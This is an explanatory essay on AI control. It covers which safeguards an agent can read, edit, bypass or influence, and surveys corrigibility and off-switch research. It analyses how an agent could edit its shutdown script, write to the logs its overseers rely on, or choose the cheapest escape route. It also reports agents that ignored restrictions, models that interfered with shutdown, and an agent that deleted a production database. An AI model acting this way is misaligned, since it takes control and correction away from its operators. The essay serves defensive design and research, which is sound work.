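# Software-Reachable Safeguards and Controls Outside an AI System's Action Space

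## What separates a safeguard an AI system can reach from one it cannot?

The word *control* covers all the arrangements people use to limit, correct or stop an AI system they run. A company writes instructions that the system receives before it starts work. The developer trains it to decline certain requests. Another program screens its actions, and an administrator has some way to shut it off. More remote controls include the firm that supplies the electricity, the bank that holds the company's accounts, and the courts.

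Controls differ in how often they fail and in whether the AI system can reach them. A *software-reachable safeguard* is a control that the system can alter, disable or avoid through its own actions, while an *external control* is one that it cannot. For example, an AI system that works on a company's server may be able to edit the file that holds its instructions, but it has no way to open a locked cabinet in the basement. If that cabinet holds the switch for the server's power, whoever has the key can stop the server without the system's cooperation. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two examples and are harder to classify.

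### What an agent is made of

The difference mattered little in practice while language models only wrote text for people to read. It matters for *agents*, systems that act on computers and, through them, on whatever the computers control. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries describe an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning routines, with privileges to act.

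Four components of an AI agent matter for control. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and returns text but changes nothing on its own. The *surrounding program* passes text to the model and reads the reply. When the reply contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. *Tools* are what the model can use in this way, such as a web browser, a payment interface, or a *shell*, which runs commands. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that other machines use to identify the agent and determine what it may do on them.

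The model and the program around it are easy to confuse, but the distinction is important. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows.

An agent's *action space* is everything it can cause to happen through its outputs, tools, credentials and connections. A list of its tools understates this space, because a shell is a single tool that can run thousands of programs, a credential for one service may open another, and an agent that can send a message can get a person to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that action spaces vary with the type of product. Browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages, while command-line agents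 edit files and run terminal commands. Agents for business workflows mostly work through connectors to customer databases and tend to be more limited.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), a mathematical treatment of agents that accept correction, gives the widest definition of an action space. Its set of actions *A* contains every sequence of commands that the agent could send, at any time, to any device or subordinate agent that might exist. Existing devices ignore commands addressed to devices that do not exist. Adding a device or subordinate agent therefore never enlarges the set, but it increases the share of commands that will be obeyed. The definition leaves open whether an action space has a fixed boundary in practice.

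### Detection, decision, enforcement

Every working control has three parts: *detection*, *decision* and *enforcement*. If an agent may not delete customer records, for example, something has to detect that a deletion is about to happen, someone or something has to decide whether to allow it, and something has to block it if it is forbidden. The everyday names for safeguards tend to refer to only one of these parts. A "monitor" detects, a "policy" is a decision somebody made in advance, and a "kill switch" enforces, but only after somebody has seen a reason to press it and decided to.

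The decision behind a safeguard can be made separately from its enforcement. Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. The operating system enforces the access limit, which holds even when the agent has misjudged what it is doing. An approval requirement has a person decide before the agent acts, and that person may be tired or in a hurry. Both can guard the same file, but the operating system applies a decision an administrator made earlier, while the approval prompt depends entirely on someone's attention at the time.

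### Four tests of reach

An AI system's ability to reach a control depends on whether it can read the control, edit it, act without going through it, or influence the person who operates it.

Being able to read a control is the least serious of these. Knowing the rules of a payment limit does not let anyone exceed it, and a good lock stays secure after its design is published. Knowledge matters when a control depends on surprise, as a random inspection does, or when reading the control reveals a gap in it. A control that the system can read is therefore not within reach for that reason alone, but it still has to pass the other tests.

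Protecting a control from editing means protecting more than its code. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) requires that the controlled system have no write access to a control's code, configuration, decision logic or stored state. Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, the company behind the authorisation software presented in the paper, so they have an interest in a standard that their product meets. The list is still sound, because changing a threshold in a settings file can undo a control as thoroughly as changing the program that reads the file. Detection also has writable parts, chiefly logs, so the Australian Signals Directorate guidance advises organisations to deny agents write access to logs and to prohibit them from modifying their own privileges.

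A control governs only the actions that pass through it, so Dobrin and Chmiel want it placed on the only path between the system and the consequence, where the system cannot choose whether to call it. This placement is hard to achieve. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for checking the actions of many agents against common policies, explicitly limits its guarantee to actions that go through components fitted with its checks.

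A small simulation in Holtman's paper isolates an agent's influence over the people who control a safeguard. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. A petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car earns 1 throughout. Without interference, the people finish deliberating and press the button at the end of step six, and the agent switches from petrol to electric cars. But the agent can give up one petrol car in ten to lobby for delay, and it does so whenever lobbying has any effect. If each act of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people never press the button during the 25 steps.

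The agent in this simulation never touches the button and responds correctly whenever people press it. Holtman made the agent all-knowing, so the figures can't be used to predict how real systems will behave. They do show that even when a button works perfectly, an agent can still reach it through the people whose job is to press it. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that their own design has a related gap. An operator who signs a malicious policy leaves evidence that outsiders can find, but nothing in the software stops the operator.

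### One agent, eight controls

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its billing software. The agent has a shell on a company server, under an ordinary account without administrator rights. The program surrounding the model runs under the same account. The model itself runs on its developer's machines and exchanges text with the server over the internet. The agent can also post messages to the company's staff. This arrangement is not unusual or especially careless.

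The *system prompt* is the text that the surrounding program places before the model at the start of each session. It is part of the model's context window, the text the model works from, and the company keeps the master copy in a file on the server. The agent must read the prompt for it to work, and if the agent's account owns the file, the agent can also rewrite it. An administrator can prevent that by taking ownership of the file, but this protects only the wording. The prompt still cannot block a command, because commands do not pass through it on their way to the shell.

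*Refusal training* is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are on the developer's machines, where an account on a billing server cannot reach them. This is misleadingly reassuring, for reasons that need separate discussion.

A *monitor in the same process* is a library that the company loads into the surrounding program to inspect the model's requests before the tools run. Although it sits between the model and the shell in the design, it shares its memory and rights with the program it inspects, and the operating system does not separate them. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that such monitors fail because of where they are placed, so patching each failure individually doesn't address the cause. They limit this argument to systems with enough access to their own runtime, which they call *escapable*. An agent with a shell is escapable, but the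 same library might be quite safe for an agent whose only tool looks up the weather, since that agent would not be.

The *permission check under a separate account* is a small program that holds the only credential for the customer database. The agent sends it requests, which the program carries out or refuses. The operating system prevents the agent's account from changing the other account's files or memory. This restriction is a *privilege boundary*, a limit that a program cannot cross unless it has been given the rights to do so. The agent can still learn something about the rules from the refusals, and it could bypass the check if it found a second database credential forgotten in another file.

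The shutdown script stops the agent's processes when an operator runs it. Somebody put it in the agent's own directory for convenience, so the agent can read and edit it. The script also doesn't stop any work the agent has started on another machine. Dobrin and Chmiel cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which leading models interfered with their own shutdown in a meaningful fraction of trials.

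The *separate processor* is a management chip on the server's circuit board. It has its own memory and its own network port, through which an administrator can halt the machine. Software on the main processor can request a temperature reading but cannot reach the chip's program unless the manufacturer lets the main processor install the chip's updates. The *circuit breaker* sits in an electrical panel that feeds the server, and no data line runs to it. It opens when the current is too high or when a staff member opens it by hand. The *outside authority* might be a regulator, a court or the company's bank, which could order the service shut down or freeze an account. It acts on information, much of which the company reports and some of which the agent may have drafted.

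| Control | Where it resides | Who can change it | Read? | Edit? | Act around it? | Influence its operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Context window; master file on the server | Staff, and the agent if its account owns the file | Yes | If its account owns the file | Yes, no action passes through it | Yes |
| Refusal training | Model weights at the developer | The developer | Not as a file | No | Yes, whenever the model does not refuse | No separate operator while it runs |
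| Monitor in the same process | Memory of the surrounding program | Anyone with the agent's account | Yes | Yes | Yes, through anything it does not inspect | Yes |
| Permission check | Another account on the server | Administrators | In part, from its answers | No, while the privilege boundary holds | Only with another credential | Yes, by messages to administrators |
| Shutdown script | The agent's directory | Anyone with the agent's account | Yes | Yes | Yes, through work on other machines | Yes |
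| Separate processor | Management chip | Administrators and the manufacturer | Sensor readings only | No, unless it takes updates from the server | Through work on other machines | Yes, by messages to administrators |
| Circuit breaker | Electrical panel | Electrical staff | No | No | Through work on other machines | Indirectly |
| Outside authority | Another institution | The institution and its lawmakers | Published rules only | No | Where its powers end | Indirectly, through reports |

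The editing column divides the controls fairly cleanly, but the paths and influence columns do not, and no control has an outright "no" in both of those. Under a strict reading of the definition, then, this agent faces no external control. The company could change that for some controls without altering the controls themselves. If it cut the server's connection to other machines, the agent could no longer leave work running elsewhere, and the circuit breaker would come much closer to meeting the definition.

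Outsiders can seldom fill in such a table for a commercial product. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously had none. Only nine had documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine, which confines the agent's actions to a closed environment. The survey relied on public information up to the end of 2025, so some agents may have had controls that were not publicly documented. Outsiders also can't tell from the existence of a stop button which component stops the agent or whose account that component runs under.

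### Why refusal training is a special case

In most of the table's rows, the control is separate from what it controls. In refusal training they are the same, because the network that would produce a harmful command also recognises it as harmful, decides to decline, and declines. When that behaviour goes wrong, the control fails too, and no second component remains to enforce the refusal. The "no" under editing therefore means little for refusal training, because the agent gets past it whenever the model does not refuse, without having to alter anything.

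In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that when a model writes text, any harm is a function *h*(out(*a*)) of the output alone, which a model can in principle learn from examples. The harm in an action comes instead from exceeding the authority that the user granted. An action *a* oversteps when auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*, where auth(*a*) is the authority it exercises and *A* is the authority granted. A command to delete an account reads the same whether or not the user was entitled to order it, so no amount of training on outputs can teach a model to distinguish the two cases. They add that the same is true of whether a command carries out the user's wish or an instruction planted by someone else.

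In one study, a model trained to resist planted instructions rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, but carried out unauthorised account deletions in 78% of a differently worded set. The same kind of training made models fail at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for versions without that training.

An operator can write the granted authority into the prompt, in which case the model does see *A*. Li and Zhao's premise therefore usually holds in practice, but it need not. Their conclusion, that enforcement belongs outside the model at the point where it acts, still holds for a simpler reason. Without outside enforcement, only the model itself keeps it within its permissions, even if it knows them perfectly.

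External enforcement seems an insufficient reason to remove defensive training from models, though some treat it as one. A permission check tests whether an action is authorized. If an agent has permission to message staff, a misleading message passes the check as easily as an honest one, and the model's own dispositions are then the only safeguard. Refusal training makes bad actions less frequent but cannot put a limit on them.

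### Software, hardware and the most reachable part

A software safeguard can be out of an AI system's reach, just as a hardware one can. The permission check in the example is entirely software, and the agent cannot edit it. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes separating the part of an agent that reasons from the part that executes, draws on a precedent from operating systems, which have long kept ordinary programs away from the system's core. Some operating systems also enforce rules on the flow of information that no user can override, a kind of policy the paper calls "structural, not advisory". Dobrin and Chmiel tested their separate checking process with an adversary that made 704 attempts to change the protected core of a self-modifying system, and the process refused every one. They built both the process and the adversary, so the result shows that the arrangement can hold but is weak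 evidence that it would hold against an opponent they had not designed. Security engineers use the term *reference monitor* for software that meets their strict conditions for being trusted in this role.

Claude Code includes both kinds of safeguard. A rule that blocks a command does so by matching the command's text, and Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual form of the command but is not a security boundary around the program. For limits that must hold however a command is written, Anthropic recommends a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network.

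Hardware can fail the tests, and software can pass them, because the word "hardware" describes what enforces a limit but not who can adjust it. If the company replaces its circuit breaker with one that accepts commands over the office network, so that the electrician can reset it from home, the metal contacts still interrupt the current. But the setting that controls them is now behind a password on a network that the agent can use. A chip's power limit has the same problem if the driver software on the server can change it.

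*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission rules, which set out what an agent should do, from a sandbox, which limits what it can do, and observes that no sandbox contains a physical action. Once a robot arm has knocked over a glass, the action cannot be undone. In the robot system the paper describes, fixed checks therefore run before each movement, in a part of the program that the model cannot skip or argue its way past. These checks are also software, but they are out of the model's reach because it can only propose movements and cannot alter the program that carries them out.

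A control is only as far out of an AI system's reach as the most reachable part of the chain from detection to enforcement. In the locked cabinet example, the guard with the key opens the breaker when a dashboard shows trouble, and the dashboard takes its figures from a log on the agent's server. If the agent's account can write to that log, the cabinet, the lock and the guard's integrity add very little protection, because the agent can keep the guard from learning about the trouble. Moving the log to a machine that the agent cannot write to would help, but a better breaker would not. If there are two complete controls that share no part, the agent would have to reach both.

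The same control can also be external for one system and reachable for another. Holtman notes that designers can often make a limited system such as a self-driving car easy to correct by building in an emergency off switch and making sure that nothing the system can move can damage the switch or keep people from using it. This is feasible because a car has few actuators, and an engineer can check the motor, brakes and steering to confirm that none of them reaches the switch. The problem becomes hard, he argues, for a general agent that can create new actuators or take control of existing ones, which he thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do. An engineer can't check every actuator such an agent might come to control, so the same switch would no longer provide the same assurance.

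### Advisory and terminal controls

Reach describes what a system could do to a control. Controls also differ in whether their decisions depend on cooperation. An *advisory control* works only if the system, or someone it can influence, goes along with its decision. The decision of a *terminal control* takes effect whatever the system does. A system prompt is advisory because it works only if the system follows it. An open circuit breaker is terminal for the server behind it because nothing the system does will close it. A control can be advisory even when the system cannot alter it. For example, the system cannot edit a regulator's order, but the order is still advisory if it works only through the company's compliance and the company relies on the system for its view of the matter.

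Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested how current agents respond to instructions of this kind. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks, each combining an objective with a restriction or stop condition, and gave them to agents running on GPT-5.2. The agents continued on the forbidden course in 63% of cases. Two kinds of add-on safety package reduced this to 58% and 59%. According to Li and colleagues, in many failures the agent acknowledged the restriction but carried on, treating it as a conversational preference rather than a binding command.

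Their scoring can count an attempt at a prohibited action as a failure even if something later blocks it. The figures therefore measure how often agents yield, which is what an advisory control depends on. They provide little information about terminal controls. A newer model might yield more often, but that would not make any of its controls less advisory.

The difference matters financially in insurance. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme called CER for judging whether an organisation could pass on to an insurer a loss that its own AI system helped to cause. The scheme covers the control boundary (C), meaning whether the system had enforceable limits; the evidence (E) needed to reconstruct what it did; and the insurance response (R), meaning whether a policy covers the result. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and a loss counts as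 ready for transfer only if all three score at least 2.

For the boundary score, Leung and colleagues rank controls by what enforces them. Technical controls, enforced by authentication, authorisation or the running environment, count as evidence of a boundary. Human review counts as partial evidence, and they cite an Anthropic analysis which found that Claude Code users approved most permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Prompts and written policies are insufficient, and a prohibition that exists only in that form scores 0, however good the organisation's records and insurance are. Assessors must also consider misuse by a legitimate user, misbehaviour by the model with no attacker present, and manipulation from outside. The lowest of the three results becomes the score.

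Leung and colleagues' leading case is an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. By the founder's account, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups despite instructions to leave production alone. They score the boundary at 0 because the instruction was the only safeguard.

CER is a proposal illustrated with three public incidents, and it does not yet include a test of whether two assessors would give the same case the same score. Its boundary ranking also doesn't address whether the agent can reach a control. For example, it lists a runtime guardrail that prevents a prohibited output as a technical control, but doesn't consider whether the guardrail runs in the agent's own process. The rubric does mark down controls that are "bypassable", but it leaves the assessor to find out which ones are. For the monitor on the billing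 server, one assessor might award a 2 because the control is deployed and repeatable, while another might award only a 1 after asking which account can edit it.

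## Why would an AI system interfere with a control it can reach?

There are two arguments for expecting some AI systems to interfere with controls they can reach, even if nobody trained them to value their own survival. The incentive argument is that a system that plans ahead will often find that being stopped would get in the way of its goal. This could give the agent on the billing server a reason to edit its own shutdown script, beyond simply being able to. The selection argument is that training can reinforce behaviour that avoids a check, even in a system that doesn't plan.

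### Staying in operation as a means

Suppose an agent picks its actions by predicting how well each will serve its goal, and the goal is to reconcile 10,000 invoices. If an operator stops the agent after 4,000, the other 6,000 remain undone. The agent therefore scores a plan in which it keeps running above one in which it stops partway. If some easy action makes a stop less likely, a plan that includes that action scores higher than one that doesn't. The same holds for almost any other goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits the argument to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and repeats a short version by co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

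The reasoning also applies to attempts to change the goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function *U*, a numerical score for outcomes, although its programmers meant to give it a different function, *U\**. Even if the agent works out exactly what they meant, it still judges a switch to *U\** by *U*, which scores the switch as a loss.

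The argument applies only if the agent cares about what happens after it might be stopped and can both predict and affect the stop. An agent that considers only its next step loses nothing if an operator halts it an hour later, and one whose replacement would finish the invoices equally well loses very little. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) accept the argument but cite philosophers, including David Thorstad, who dispute that its conclusion is inevitable. Training does not give a language model a goal that engineers can look up, so only experiments can show how far a given model meets these conditions.

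### Why a built-in shutdown function does not last

The simplest safeguard is a function in the agent's code that halts it when someone presses a button. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this fails by default once the agent can modify its own code: the agent will keep the function only if its goal gives it a reason to. Suppose the rest of the code searches for ways to make more paperclips. If the agent correctly predicts that the shutdown function will lead to fewer paperclips, the search will find that deleting the function is one way to make more.

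Current agents rarely have access to their own weights, so self-modification in this strong sense is mostly hypothetical. But the argument applies to anything the agent can write to, which on the billing server includes the shutdown script, the program around the model, and the monitor inside that program.

The alternative is to change the agent's goals. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They set four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

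To find out whether a utility function could produce such behaviour, they study a single case, a button that shuts the agent down. The programmers have a function *N* for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a function *S* that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function *U* that meets five conditions:

1. *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
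2. *U* gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. *U* gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. *U* gives it a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximises *N*.

The second and third conditions are in tension. Suppose that finishing the task scores 10 points and that the programmers will press the button with probability one half. If shutting down scores 0, the agent expects 5 points. It can raise that to 9 by giving up 1 point to make the press impossible, so it has a reason to resist. If shutting down scores 20, the agent expects 15 points and would get 20 if the press were certain. An agent that could not reach the button might then behave badly on purpose until somebody pressed it.

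Setting the shutdown score to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only as long as the task is worth 10. Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, a technique that adjusts the score as circumstances change. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its score under *S* plus a correction, E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press], where E is the expected value. On average, the agent then scores the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any score to influence the press.

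The agent will also make no effort to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines respond to a shutdown command, but this would take slightly longer. *S* might rate runaway machinery as a disaster, but the correction cancels that penalty exactly, so the agent skips the extra work, however little time it would take. This breaks the fourth condition even though the agent does not resist shutdown.

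In another counterexample, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction is calculated only from cases where the button stays unpressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, which breaks the third condition.

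Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five conditions. They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for kinds of influence that the penalties did not cover. They consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. That is a good reason to work on the disposition of AI systems, but it does not help an operator who has to run a system before anyone knows how to build one that does not want to resist.

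### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to get deference from uncertainty instead. In their game, a robot's goal is to maximise the utility *U* of a human, but only the human knows what *U* is. The robot has thought of an action and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

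A human who judges perfectly allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

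The robot defers in this game because it can learn about *U* from the human's decision. If lightning switched it off instead, the robot would learn nothing about *U*. Waiting for such a random event is worth some fraction of E[*U*], so it can't be better than both acting and switching off.

A human who makes mistakes gives the robot less information. Let *p* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whatever the stakes. The robot gets the +10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − *p*) and the −20 with probability 0.4 × *p*, so the expected value of waiting is 6 − 14*p*. This is positive until *p* reaches about 0.43, a very high error rate. Above that, the robot does best to switch itself off.

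Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*p*, so deferring is better only if *p* is below about 0.095. If the robot is 99% sure, that threshold for *p* falls to about 0.02. A robot that is completely sure of *U* has a reason to bypass any human who might stop a good action.

| Option | 60% sure of +10 | 95% sure of +10 |
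|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a judge with error rate *p* | 6 − 14*p* | 9.5 − 10.5*p* |

People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't use a flat error rate. In their model, the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means poorer judgement. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the +10 action about 12% of the time and wrongly permits the −20 action about 2% of the time. The robot that is 60% sure still waits. For the robot that is 95% sure, waiting is worth about 8.35, slightly less than acting, so it acts.

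They also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and with the human's sensitivity to *U*. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. As the robot learns more about what people want, σ² shrinks and the robot has less reason to defer.

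A robot sometimes should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a robot to bypass a competent adult it had wrongly judged unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes deference as depending on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. Both are the agent's own estimates, so the off switch in this game is an advisory control.

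### What the game takes for granted

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more and produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

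The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself whether to act. Their analysis covers only one round. In a game with many rounds, a robot that lets itself be switched off gives up every later round as well as the proposed action, so it may do better to drop the proposal and stay on.

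Soares and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the uncertainty may be about the wrong thing. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study people's reactions carefully to find out. It would still resist being stopped from drugging them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. Stopping the system would help only if the programmers had allowed for the possibility that the goal itself was mistaken.

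Finally, the robot starts out trying to serve the human. A robot that was uncertain about human wishes but indifferent to them would have no reason to wait. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that giving an AI system the aim of serving humans is a difficult open problem.

### When disabling the switch pays

Hudson's variant of the game drops the assumption of shared goals. The system gets *V* if it completes its task and 0 if a human stops it. It chooses simultaneously whether to disable the off switch, which reduces its payoff by *c* (less than *V*), and whether to obey stop requests.

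In Hudson's example, the human is going to ask for a stop. If the system can ignore the request, its best choice is to leave the switch alone and carry on, because that yields *V*, while disabling the switch yields only *V* − *c*. If an engineer makes stop requests binding, leaving the switch alone yields 0, so the system disables it. The change fixes a real defect but gives the system a reason to tamper that it did not have before.

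An AI system can have a reason to disable the switch even when a stop is not certain. Suppose finishing the task is worth *V*, and disabling the switch reduces that value by *c*. If a human will ask for a stop with probability *q*, leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − *q*)*V* and disabling it is worth *V* − *c*. Disabling is worth more whenever *qV* > *c*. If *V* is 10 and *c* is 1, this is true once the chance of a stop is above 10%.

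A system usually has several ways to escape a stop, and only the one that takes the least effort matters to this calculation. Suppose a task is worth 10 and three escape routes take 1, 3 and 8 units of effort, measured on the same scale. Closing the first route raises the threshold, the chance of a stop above which escape is worthwhile, from 10% to 30%, and closing the second raises it to 80%. Each repair helps, but it also shifts the incentive to interfere to the next part the system can reach, which may be the log that feeds the operator's dashboard or the operator's own judgement. If the task is worth 100 instead, the route that takes 8 units is worthwhile at any chance of a stop above 8%, so a barrier that is adequate for routine work may be too weak for a more valuable task.

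Detection makes tampering less worthwhile. If an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability *s* and a failed attempt leads to a certain stop, the attempt is worth *sV* − *c*. With *V* = 10, *c* = 1 and an even chance of a stop if the system leaves the switch alone, the system gains from trying only if *s* is above 60%. An alarm that reliably reports tampering can therefore protect a switch that is easy to disable, provided that the system can't reach the alarm. The system still has an incentive to interfere with an external control, but no action available to it would let it do so.

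Hudson's own remedy removes the incentive by changing the reward. For each action, the designer calculates what it would be worth if the system could ignore stop requests without any loss. The system receives that amount whether or not it obeys, plus a small bonus δ for obeying. In the example with *V* = 10 and *c* = 1, leaving the switch alone and obeying earns 10 + δ, disabling the switch and obeying earns 9 + δ, and leaving it alone and ignoring requests earns 10. The system therefore earns the most by obeying and gains nothing from tampering. This requires a system that considers only its immediate reward, but the predictions used to set that reward account for long-term effects, so performance need not suffer.

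Hudson proves that the resulting goal meets the conditions of Soares and colleagues for the shutdown button, with an extension that covers newly built agents. Hudson also tests the method in two small simulated grid worlds. The proof applies to a goal that designers specify, which training may not produce in a large model. Hudson also notes that the method does not strictly discourage tampering that has no downside for the system, so even a system with the right reward needs a switch that is hard to disable.

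### Learning that ignores interruptions

A system that learns from experience can learn to avoid its off switch even if no one gave it a reason to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and brings it indoors, so it earns nothing. The expected reward for carrying a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The human only wanted to protect the robot from the rain but taught it to avoid the more important job.

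According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a designer can easily make any policy interruptible in this setting, but doing so may change what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, so that the agent does not observe it as part of the task.

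Whether that works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action as the reward received plus the value of the best next action, even if the agent did not take that next action. An interruption therefore doesn't lower the estimate for what came before it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action the agent actually took. If a human forced that action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the situation that led to the interruption, and the agent learns to avoid that situation. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

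They left open whether the same could easily be done for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly according to the rewards it earns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for learning agents, lists policy gradient, one such method, among those that are not safely interruptible as they stand but can sometimes be made so with a simple modification. This matters because developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods.

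An agent that people always interrupt in the same situation may never explore enough to learn the task. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee therefore depends on letting some early presses of the button have no effect, which would worry a safety engineer, though the chance that a press works rises towards 100% over time. Arbital notes that the proofs also cover only agents that neither reason about themselves nor modify themselves. Safe interruptibility removes a bias from learning, but it does not deal with an agent that understands what the button does and plans accordingly.

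### Obedience is one condition of three

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from the goal that the human should be no worse off for having used the system. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one. Requiring it to obey stop requests addresses only the second problem.

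They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any agents it has created. In symbols, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1, where "do" means that the request is imposed from outside and not merely observed.
- *Vigilance*: the system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
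- *Caution*: shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

These suffice because a vigilant human asks for a stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system then stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the system had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than zero.

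Caution covers a case that the other two conditions miss. Suppose the billing agent made itself the only system that could issue the company's invoices. A well-informed manager might then rightly decide not to stop it, and the agent would have avoided shutdown without disobeying or deceiving anyone.

Carey and Everitt model the system's decision whether to obey separately from the shutdown, so their definition covers cases where a human shuts the system down regardless of what it decides. A circuit breaker can therefore provide obedience for a single machine, even if the system running on it decides to continue. It does not provide vigilance or caution, which depend on what the system tells people and how much the company has come to rely on the system.

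The definition allows a shutdown-instructable system to manipulate people about other matters if it also does enough good. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer and manipulates its user into providing more computing power. The definition also assumes constant supervision, and it describes a system together with a particular human, so a system can meet it with one operator and fail it with another. However, it is easier to test than a definition based on intentions because it refers to behaviour.

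### Selection without an incentive

All of these proposals treat the system as weighing outcomes or estimating their value. Maier and colleagues also argue from the training process. Training searches for settings of a model's weights that score well. A control that restricts the model rules out some high-scoring courses of action, so settings that lead the model to get around the control tend to score higher, and continued training favours them.

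For example, suppose a developer trains an agent on business tasks, and a faulty permission check refuses one in five legitimate requests. If every task involves one such request, attempts that go through the check succeed at most 80% of the time. A few attempts happen to take a path that the check does not cover, and 95% of them succeed. Training that reinforces whatever came before success will make that path more common. This can happen even if the agent does not know what the check is for, expect to be stopped or want to survive. The warehouse robot likewise learned to stay indoors without any concept of shutdown.

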